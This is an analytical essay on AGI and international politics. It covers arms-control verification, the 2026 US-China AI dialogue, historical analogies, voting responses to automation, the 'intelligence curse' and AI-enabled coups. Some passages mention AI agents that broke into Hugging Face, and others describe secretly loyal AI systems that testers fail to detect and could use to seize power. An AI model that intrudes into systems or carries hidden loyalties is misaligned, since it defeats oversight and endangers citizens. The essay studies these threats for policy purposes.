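An enforceable limit on AI would ease the commitment problem, since neither side would have to fear a sudden shift in power. But states have seldom agreed to limit arms races, even though they are wasteful. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes this to a problem with inspection. An agreement needs enough inspection to detect cheating, but inspection also shows a rival what weapons a state has, where they are and how to attack them. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection can detect cheating without revealing too much. During the Cold War, satellites could count missile silos without revealing how the warheads worked. If the only way to detect cheating is to look inside laboratories and command systems, there may be no such level, even if both governments sincerely want an agreement.

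Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in their chapter of the Perry World House volume that AI is a particularly hard case because its civilian and military uses are closely intertwined and often rely on identical systems. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector checking whether a data centre was working for the army might have to see both a company's commercial secrets and the state's military ones.

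They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would try to make military AI recognisable without restricting AI in general. Members would agree on standards for military systems, such as verifiable watermarks, special hardware or safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant products, help with the cost of compliance and shut non-members out of valuable markets.

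The cartel would pressure companies that want customers, but an army developing a secret system has no customers to lose and good reason to leave off the watermark. Separating military from civilian AI also does not address the risks from civilian systems, such as the agents from a commercial developer that broke into Hugging Face. The proposal would do more to reduce confusion about weapons already in use than to limit a race to AGI.

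Researchers who work on verification are more optimistic and propose starting with the hardware. Brundage explains that training a frontier model requires very large numbers of advanced chips. A few companies dominate their production, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. Large data centres also take years to build, in plain view, and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could therefore track the chips and audit whether their owners had followed agreed rules. An audit that could establish compliance without revealing the model's design or its other uses would reduce the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. States could enforce the rules by supplying new chips only to owners who comply, or by requiring chips that can be deactivated remotely.

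Tracking hardware solves only part of the problem, as Brundage acknowledges. A customer in one country may be using chips in another, visible signs such as power use do not show what a chip is computing, and better algorithms let a developer do more with the same hardware. The audits still need a lot of research.

Events since his chapter have made the task harder. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy, because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thinks China is many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to follow two supply chains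 that share less technology, and the United States will no longer be able to withhold chips as a penalty.

### The US-China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which agree on almost everything except the name. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that neither government specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information it would share.

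Bessent has suggested topics including agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This fits Fearon's 2025 suggestion that the United States and China might cooperate against AI-assisted terrorism, much as the United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In November Bessent said work on the dialogue and the channel had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That exchange could reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps, depending on how much each side reveals.

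Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers more military decisions but is no more precise. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the commitment will work.

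These results are close to what Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts. The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to state a principle, none of which requires inspectors. An inspector checking that a human approves every major strike would need access to command systems that no army wants a rival to see. Bessent has not named inspection of data centres as a topic, although governments may keep such proposals private. VOA quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

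The dialogue also has not eased the commitment problem. Neither side has accepted a limit on how powerful its AI may become, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Like preventive attacks, export controls aim to stop a rival from catching up, but they do not use force. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, yet the summit went ahead and was warm. If China's leaders thought the controls would leave them permanently weaker, the theory of preventive war would predict more alarm in Beijing.

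The incident channel offers an early test of how far secrecy is the obstacle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Neither step would let foreign inspectors into a laboratory. If the governments fail to take even these steps, mistrust or domestic politics must be holding them back as well.

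## Historical comparisons

Several arguments about AGI and war, including Kreps's, rest on comparisons with the Cold War. Analysts who compare AI with radio or electricity reach quite different conclusions, so it matters how analysts choose their cases.

### Choosing cases

A researcher should state the question before looking for cases. "Will the US government own the leading AI developer when AGI arrives?" and "Will the US and China agree to limit AGI?" concern different decisions, and a case that helps with one may be useless for the other. The researcher should then pick cases by their starting conditions, such as who owned the technology and who paid for it, without regard to the outcome. Some should be cases where the outcome in question did not occur. If a study includes only technologies that governments took over, any feature they share will look like a cause, even if technologies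 that stayed private had it too. It also helps to list how each case differs from AGI and to judge whether each difference makes the outcome more or less likely.

People rarely look for more than one historical comparison unless told to. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspect that most people find one case that supports their forecast and stop looking. They describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing it only with Milford Haven in Wales. Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

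Looking at a wider set of similar cases can greatly change a forecast. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once asked a team designing a school curriculum how long its proposal would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced member of the team to recall similar projects. The man said that about 40% of those teams had given up and that the others had all taken at least seven years, which was close to the eight years that Kahneman's team eventually took.

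### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong turned this kind of search into a procedure. Each expert reads a description of a new situation, lists as many similar cases as possible, and notes each one's similarities and differences. The expert then rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10 and matches its outcome to one of several possible outcomes of the new situation. An administrator always forecasts the outcome matched to the case that the expert rated most similar.

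They tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, which they disguised where necessary so that experts would not recognise them. The conflicts included a hostile takeover of a telephone company, a nurses' pay dispute and a standoff between two countries over a dam. The table gives the average accuracy across the eight.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
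| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts who thought of one case | 38% |
| Experts who thought of two or more | 56% |
| Experts who thought of two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Neither long experience of managing conflicts nor discussion with colleagues improved accuracy. In 22 instances, experts' forecasts contradicted their own cases. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, compared with 45% when the rule was applied to the same experts' cases.

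These results are encouraging but fragile. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. Accuracy also fell to 39% or 40% when they tried four other rules, which combined all the cases instead of using each expert's closest one. Structured analogies still beat unaided judgment under those rules, but by about half as much.

The benefit for AGI is probably closer to the bottom of this range. Many people have lived through a pay dispute or a company takeover, but nobody has direct experience of a government facing AGI. Forecasts based on second-hand accounts were right only 37% of the time in the experiment. The method should work better on narrower questions with many precedents, such as whether a technology company will accept a government's conditions for a contract.

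### Government control

The American government created the nuclear industry itself and never took it from private owners, though nuclear technology is the usual precedent for a state takeover of AI. President Roosevelt authorised the Manhattan Project in December 1941, and the government paid for the research, the uranium and the factories. Private companies such as DuPont built and ran some of the plants as contractors. There was still no civilian nuclear industry to nationalise at the time of the first nuclear test in July 1945.

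After the war, American politicians fought over whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how a bill backed by the military reached Congress in October 1945 and a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon followed in December. Liberals generally wanted civilian oversight, while conservatives preferred the military. Senior scientists such as J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, supported the military-backed bill, but most rank-and-file scientists opposed it. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the country's fissionable material and the plants that produced it. Private companies could not own nuclear reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

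Radio is a better test of what a government does when private companies develop a technology first. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the Navy took over or closed almost all private radio stations. After the armistice, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to make naval control permanent, and Congress refused. Naval officers then persuaded General Electric not to sell its best transmitters to the British-controlled Marconi company. In 1919 General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America, which bought Marconi's American business, limited foreign ownership and let a naval officer attend its board meetings. The government returned the private stations in 1920 and began comprehensive licensing in 1927.

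These histories suggest that state ownership is more likely to last when the state already pays for the technology, few private customers depend on it, its military value is obvious, and the government can control a scarce material needed to make it. Early nuclear technology met all four conditions. Radio had military value but also had private owners and civilian users, and the Navy could not keep it after the war. A government that seizes an industry during a war may therefore need some of the other conditions to keep it. Two cases are too few to establish which conditions are necessary, so these are hypotheses to test on other technologies.

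AI companies look more like the radio companies. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead AI development, that the technology is already in use around the world, and that far more people know how to build it than knew how to build the atomic bomb. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but thousands of businesses use them for ordinary purposes. In peacetime, we should therefore expect the US government to leave the companies in private hands while restricting foreign access, demanding better security and putting officials close to management. The June 2026 order that suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models fits this pattern. A war with China would make a temporary government takeover much more likely.

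Unlike any radio company, a company close to AGI might seem likely to build something that could overpower the government, which seriously weakens the radio comparison. If officials believed this, they could take control of the company in peacetime despite the cost to investors and customers. The histories of nuclear technology and radio don't show how likely officials are to believe it, or how quickly they would act.

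### International control

Scientists made most of the early proposals to share control of nuclear weapons. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiations. Bohr believed he had impressed Roosevelt, but their meeting mainly led the President to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Under a plan Bush proposed in November 1945, countries would first share basic science and then accept inspections. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end.

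Oppenheimer's group of consultants largely wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946. They thought inspections alone could not work, and wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would fall far behind if the arrangement collapsed.

President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report. In his version, no country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters, violators would face swift punishment that might include atomic attack, and private companies would handle mining and refining. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up little until much later.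 Five days after Baruch presented it in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and that the veto remain. In December ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

Zaidi and Dafoe explain why politicians took such radical ideas seriously. Many people expected the next major war to destroy whole cities. The last war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, and governments were already building new institutions such as the United Nations. Scientists had also gained great prestige, which they used to campaign for international control.

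They attribute the failure to too many obstacles for better diplomacy to overcome. Only the United States had the bomb, so any order of steps toward international control favoured one side. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to strike Soviet facilities. Stalin was already committed to building his own bomb and did not seem to fear an arms race. Many American officials supported international control only as long as it required few concessions, because they were confident that they could stay ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the high-grade uranium and the industry to catch up soon. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

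American domestic politics also made international control harder to achieve. The fight over the Atomic Energy Act took up much of the scientists' time. Conservatives sided with the military on domestic control, and the fight pushed them to side with it on international control too. Baruch also centred his case on the veto, although critics such as Dean Acheson pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others would be free to respond whatever the rules said.

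Some of these obstacles would be smaller for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think that more equal power might have made a deal easier in 1946, and today the United States and China both have advanced AI industries. The two countries also know far more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did then. Other differences make agreement harder. AI is already valuable to the economy, its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city, and its development is harder to verify. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it has enough to retaliate, but nobody has identified a similar point for AI capabilities.

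Zaidi and Dafoe chose to study nuclear technology partly because many leaders saw it as a threat to human survival and debated international control. The history can therefore show how such a debate might unfold, but not how often a dangerous technology starts one. Because it is a single case, they advise readers to learn more from how officials formed beliefs and made decisions than from the outcome.

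The most useful of those details for AGI is the gap between what officials proposed and what they would give up. The American government kept negotiating after mid-1946 mainly for propaganda, while its bomb programme continued without interruption. An American proposal for international control of AGI would therefore be weak evidence that a treaty was close. An offer to open American data centres to inspection at the same time as Chinese ones would be much stronger evidence, because it would drop the demand in Baruch's plan that the weaker side go first. The confidence Mazarr finds among American officials today is also a warning sign, because the officials in the 1940s who thought they could stay ahead on the bomb saw little need to compromise.

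### National advantage

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies faster than their rivals do. He opposes the theory that power comes from dominating a few new industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals. He also disagrees with the assumption, common among ministers, that the country that invents a technology first will gain the most from it.

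*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses Ding's historical cases. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because it had many mechanics and engineers who could install machinery in all kinds of businesses. In the Second Industrial Revolution, Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. American companies had pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted by Ding's publisher.

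In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, so the rival theory predicts that Japan would have overtaken the United States. It did not, and Ding attributes this to computers spreading more widely through the American economy. David Kang, one of the reviewers, replies that Japan was too small to catch up and that its politicians avoided necessary reforms. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's, and its output per person about 85%. These figures show that Japan was a serious rival, but they do not rule out Kang's explanation for why it stalled.

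Training is central to Ding's account because countries need many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to a factory, a bank or a hospital, as well as a few brilliant inventors. Britain trained such engineers through evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and the United States later did so through computer science degrees. Ding also found a statistical link between software engineering training and computer use across a wider group of countries. On this basis, he thinks the United States is better placed than China to benefit from AI, despite China's many patents and scientific papers.

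Ding's theory is more useful for explaining the past than for guiding governments. Daniel Drezner objects that people recognise general-purpose technologies only in hindsight and that their benefits can take decades to appear, which is longer than most politicians plan for. Wei and Solingen add that Ding does not say in advance which kinds of training will work. Apart from the delay, these objections matter less for AI than for most technologies, because many industries already use it. The delay is a more serious problem, since a country could lose a war or suffer a coup before slow adoption made it richer.

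Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. This question is central to Ding's argument, because if AGI could do an engineer's work, a country short of engineers could have AGI redesign its factories and write the software they need.

If AGI speeds up its own adoption, a head start that would hardly matter for another technology could decide which country finishes adopting it first. Suppose country A develops a technology first and needs 20 years to spread it. Country B starts two years later but has more engineers and needs only 12, so it finishes in year 14, six years ahead of A. Now suppose the technology is AGI and makes adoption ten times as fast in both countries. A finishes in year 2, and B finishes just over a year later.

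First-mover advantage would therefore return if AGI removed most of the delay and the leading country kept AGI from others. If the developer sold AGI abroad as soon as it was ready, the head start would shrink, and Ding's prediction could still hold. AGI would not remove every cause of delay, since factories would still need electricity and equipment and the human obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would remain.

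Researchers can look for evidence on this before AGI arrives. If small companies with no software engineers start using new AI systems as thoroughly as companies with many, the shortage of skills is becoming less important and history is becoming a less reliable guide. If the gap in use stays wide, Ding's theory still applies.

### Weapon, industry or general-purpose technology

Forecasts of the transition depend heavily on which of these histories the analyst compares AGI to. The table shows the forecast based on each reference class if no other factor changes the result.

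| Question | Weapon, like the atomic bomb | Industry, like radio | General-purpose technology, like electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls development? | The state owns it | Companies own it under state influence, except in wartime | Many companies and regulators share control |
| Will rivals agree on limits? | They discuss sweeping control and fail | They agree on narrow technical rules | They agree on particular uses, if at all |
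| Which country gains most? | The first to have it, until a rival catches up | The one whose companies dominate | The one that spreads it most widely |

A small change in one similarity rating can reverse a forecast. Suppose an expert uses Green and Armstrong's rule to predict who will own AGI, and rates the atomic bomb 6 out of 10 for similarity and radio 5. The forecast is state ownership. If the expert then lowers the bomb's rating to 4, because private companies pay for AI research, the forecast becomes private ownership. Reporting only the forecast hides how close the ratings were.

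The choice of comparison also affects policy. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, examines how analogies influence debates about AI and sorts 55 of them into five groups, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025). An official who calls AI a "critical strategic asset" is likely to think of secrecy and export controls, while one who calls it a "generally enabling technology" may think first of training and investment. Maas considers neither term strictly right or wrong, as The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains, but thinks officials should choose between them carefully.

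Campaigners have a reason to choose historical comparisons that support their case. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes from the Baruch Plan that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when they would benefit, and describes the power they give up in arms control as largely symbolic. The history contradicts the second claim, because Soviet leaders had practical reasons to fear that inspections would help an attacker find their facilities. An AI treaty that treated such fears as symbolic would probably fail for the same reason. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes more modestly from the same events that partial and targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. This fits the later creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency, a weaker body that began work in 1957. Galilei is unsure which lessons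 matter most.

Opponents of regulation have also criticised the nuclear comparison. Making Science Public (2024) quotes one who argues that rules inspired by nuclear weapons would protect technology companies from competition without stopping people from building powerful AI. Licensing can favour large companies, so the warning is reasonable. But a rule that benefits a company can still be necessary, so the criticism does not show that the dangers are small.

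Analysts can compare AGI to different technologies for different questions, each time choosing cases that share the feature most likely to decide the answer. Radio is the better guide to ownership while private companies pay for development and have millions of customers. The atomic bomb is the better guide to a treaty, because inspections could again expose military secrets. Electricity is the better guide to economic gains as long as people have to do the work of adopting the technology. The comparison should change if the feature it relies on changes, for example if the army becomes the main customer for the most capable models.

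Governments can also make a historical comparison more accurate by acting on it. If American officials treat AI as a weapon, they may classify research, restrict sales and move development onto guarded sites. AI would then have fewer private customers and a larger military role, so the history of the atomic bomb would be a better guide to AI's future than it is now.

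## Statistical studies of job loss, state revenue and political regimes

Historical comparisons with AGI usually rest on one or two cases. Statistical studies of trade, oil or coups can compare many districts, countries or coup plots to estimate how strongly one change affects another. They provide evidence on what voters do when they lose jobs, and on whether rulers who need fewer people share less power with them.

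### Chinese imports and American elections

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and many American factories closed. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) measured how this changed politics in the places it hit hardest. They calculated each local labour market's exposure by weighting the growth of Chinese imports in each industry by that industry's share of local jobs. If Chinese goods take another 10% of the American furniture market, a town with 20% of its jobs in furniture has an exposure of 2 percentage points, and a town with 2% has an exposure of 0.2.

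Simply comparing exposed towns with others could mislead. If Americans suddenly wanted more furniture, imports would rise, but local factories would also hire, so the imports would look harmless. Autor and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes exposure but should affect the outcome in no other way. They chose growth in Chinese exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture sells better in all of them at once, Chinese factories have probably improved. They also controlled for each area's share of manufacturing jobs, its population and its past votes. The method can still fail if demand for the same goods rose in every rich country, or if something else was pushing the same towns to the right.

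The table compares a district more exposed than three quarters of the others with one less exposed than three quarters of them.

| Outcome | Extra change in the more exposed district |
|---|---|
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House, 2002–2010 | +11.8 points |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican, 2002–2016 | +13.2 points |
| Turnout, 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Donations from the most left-wing third of donors, 2002–2010 | about +35% |
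| Donations from the most right-wing third of donors, 2002–2010 | about +23% |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2008 | +0.9 points |

Republicans won more seats in districts exposed to Chinese imports, although their overall share of the congressional vote in those districts hardly changed. They seem to have gained votes in close districts, while Democrats gained them in districts that were already safe for one party. Anyone forecasting how voters will react to AI therefore has to specify whether the forecast is of votes or seats. Autor and colleagues also estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won the presidency in 2016 if the rise in Chinese imports had been half as large. They warn that this estimate assumes trade affected the election only through local vote shares.

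The same economic shock made counties with a white majority more likely to elect conservative Republicans and counties without one more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost in both. Voters may have wanted someone to defend their group's share of shrinking public funds, or hardship may have strengthened their sense of belonging to a group, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

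Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive", which is fair. Several of the main estimates are only just statistically significant, and an earlier study by other economists found that Democrats gained votes in exposed counties.

The most important finding for AGI is the delay between the economic shock and the electoral response. The growth in Chinese imports was almost complete by 2008, but the Republican gains in the House appeared only in 2010. If the transition to AGI takes two or three years, the main electoral response may come after governments have made the important decisions. Other responses to the imports came sooner. By 2008 donations had already polarised, and Fox News had made about four fifths of its eventual gain in audience share in exposed areas. Researchers could therefore get earlier warning of a backlash against AI by tracking donations and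 news audiences as well as elections.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Industrial robots are a closer comparison, because a machine replaces the worker. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor guide to exposure, because a man who would once have worked in a car plant may now deliver parcels and so appear unaffected by robots. Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before the robots arrived, based on characteristics such as age, education and region. They combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the country was adopting robots.

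Three researchers at Bocconi University found that people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. This is a large difference, since average support for these parties was about 5%. It remained after the researchers allowed for other known causes, such as opposition to immigration and fear of losing social status.

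*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the research, used robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, for the same reason that Autor and colleagues used other countries' imports. It found no gain for left-wing parties, although other studies show that workers at risk from automation want more redistribution. *We Were The Robots* suggests that voters no longer believed promises of compensation, that the main parties had come to offer similar economic policies, and that trade unions had lost influence over factory workers. Economic distress may also make people more hostile to immigrants, even when a machine took the job. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence that voting changed.

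If they are right, the effect of AI on elections will depend on what parties offer. A left-wing party with a believable plan to share the profits of AI might win back voters it lost after robots arrived. The people affected would also differ, because robots mainly hurt workers with little or middling education, while AI can do the work of lawyers, programmers and accountants, who have different political loyalties. We should therefore be more confident that people who lose work to AI will turn against governing parties than that they will turn to the radical right.

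### Early evidence on AI

So far, research on AI and political attitudes mostly shows associations. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* uses the European Social Survey in 26 countries and finds more support for the radical right among people in occupations more exposed to AI. It measures exposure by comparing the tasks in each occupation with the capabilities described in patents. But the interviews ended before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so few respondents can have lost work to the AI systems that people now worry about. The association may reflect the effects of older technology or the kinds of people who work in these occupations.

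*The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* distinguishes exposure from complementarity, which is how far AI helps people do their jobs rather than replacing them. It finds that both affect demand for redistribution and support for right-wing populist parties. The distinction matters because two accountants with the same exposure have very different interests if AI makes one twice as productive and the other redundant.

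In the United States, workers' politics and their use of AI are related mainly because both depend on education and occupation. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, report that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in the first quarter of 2026. The gap is no longer statistically significant once they control for education, and it reverses when they also control for occupation and industry. Republicans and Democrats were equally worried about losing their jobs to AI until the end of 2025, but by early 2026 a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened, which Bloom and Makridis cannot explain by the jobs people hold. Workers may be starting to take their views of AI from their party, in which case party leaders could shape the response to job losses before many occur.

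Geographical comparisons are harder to interpret. Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites research showing that counties with more job advertisements asking for AI skills tend to vote more Democratic. This may be because AI companies prefer to hire in liberal cities. A study that followed the same people before and after their employers adopted AI would be more convincing. Kurer and Allardice have begun such work in Switzerland. They use job advertisements to estimate which firms are adopting AI, and link the results to repeated surveys of the same households.

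### Oil and rulers who do not need taxpayers

Losing a job can change a person's vote, but AGI could also give rulers less reason to fear voters. Most governments depend on taxes that workers pay from their wages, so they have a reason to keep workers productive and reasonably content. Oil gives some governments another source of income.

Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He offered three explanations: rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on police and soldiers, and oil can make a country richer without moving people into the industrial and service jobs where they learn to organise.

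Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They pointed out that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways. Norway was a democracy and Saudi Arabia a monarchy before either sold any oil, so comparing them today provides little evidence of oil's effect. Haber and Menaldo followed each country over a long period and found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil or minerals. Some of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

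Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect of oil changed during the long period Haber and Menaldo studied. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to receive far more of the profit. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after that change. This seems the best reading of the dispute, although the 1970s also brought other changes that affected oil states. It suggests that the danger depends on who receives the money, and that a country can have a lot of oil without its rulers becoming independent of the public.

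### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to AGI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that once AI does most work more cheaply than people, companies and governments will earn their income from AI, lose their reason to invest in people and eventually stop listening to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, officials, soldiers and audiences. If AI replaces these people one role at a time, people could lose control of all three without anyone planning it.

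The argument begins with AI replacing most workers, which past automation never did. Workers who lost factory jobs usually found others, though often worse ones. Even with AGI, a country would need nurses, electricians and infantry until robots could do those jobs. This step therefore requires capable robots as well as AGI, and they could arrive soon after AGI or much later.

The next claim is that governments would depend less on workers for revenue. Consider a country with a national income of 1,000, of which 600 goes to workers and 400 to owners of capital. The government taxes wages at 25% and income from capital at 10%. AGI then doubles national income but cuts the workers' share to 20%.

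| | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 400 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 1,600 |
| Tax from wages | 150 | 100 |
| Tax from capital | 40 | 160 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 79% | 38% |

The government is richer although workers are poorer, and a general strike would cost it a smaller part of its revenue. This fits the comparison with oil, but unlike an oil field, an AI company might be able to move its data centres or profits abroad. If private companies own the AI, the government has to tax them and may come to depend on a few companies instead of its citizens. Andersen and Ross's result suggests that rulers would gain the most independence if the state owned the AI.

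Governments may still invest in people whose work or taxes they do not need. Gulf monarchies hardly tax their citizens but spend heavily on their schools and hospitals, and democracies pay large pensions to people who no longer work. These cases show that people can keep a good income without being economically useful, which counts against the bleaker versions of the intelligence curse. They are weaker evidence that people would keep political power, because Gulf citizens have little say over who governs them and pensioners vote in systems that still depend on other people's work.

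The final claim, that people would lose their influence over the state, is the hardest to test. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) predicts that elections would continue but matter less, because officials would rely on AI advice that voters cannot follow, companies would use their wealth to influence the rules, and AI would produce more of the culture that forms people's opinions. Each change would make the others harder to resist. The main objection is that voters will still have power when the process begins and can use it to protect themselves. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. The evidence that oil keeps existing autocracies in power is also stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. On this evidence, the intelligence curse threatens people in China or the Gulf more than people in Norway.

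Norway is a better guide if the transition to AGI is slow, because its voters and politicians had decades to decide what to do with their oil. The American response to Chinese imports also took years to reach Congress. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a society in which institutions hand decisions to AI because people are slow, and so lose the ability to take them back. In the simulation, the loss becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These figures come from equations that Sahoo chose, not from observations of real institutions, so they should carry almost no weight as forecasts. A better early sign of disempowerment would be that strikes and protests by workers whom AI can replace win fewer concessions than they used to.

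### Coups without soldiers

Citizens could also lose power suddenly. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants in Ghana, which had many. He argues that most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they try to join whichever side they expect to win, rather than the side they would prefer to rule. Plotters succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won, which is why they often try to seize the radio station first. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. But state television showed Boris Yeltsin defying them, units hesitated or changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days.

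Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove a leader's need for the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials. He could replace them with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could also give the systems a secret loyalty that testers fail to find, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup. The people most able to do these things are heads of government, military commanders and AI executives.

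Singh's account suggests that AI could remove the protection soldiers provide against a coup while many of them are still serving. Suppose an army has 100 units and everyone believes that a side with 60 of them will win. If people staff every unit, a plotter has to persuade 60 units that the others will join him. If 40 units are automated and obey him, he needs only 20 of the remaining 60. If 60 units are automated and obey him, the soldiers in the other 40 know he will win, and most would have little reason to resist.

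Human units have to guess what other units will do, but copies of one AI model would behave alike, so if one copy obeys an illegal order, the rest probably will too. This makes a coup easier if the developer has trained the model to obey such orders, and much harder if it has trained the model to refuse them. The people who train and test the model would therefore make the important decision, months or years before any coup attempt.

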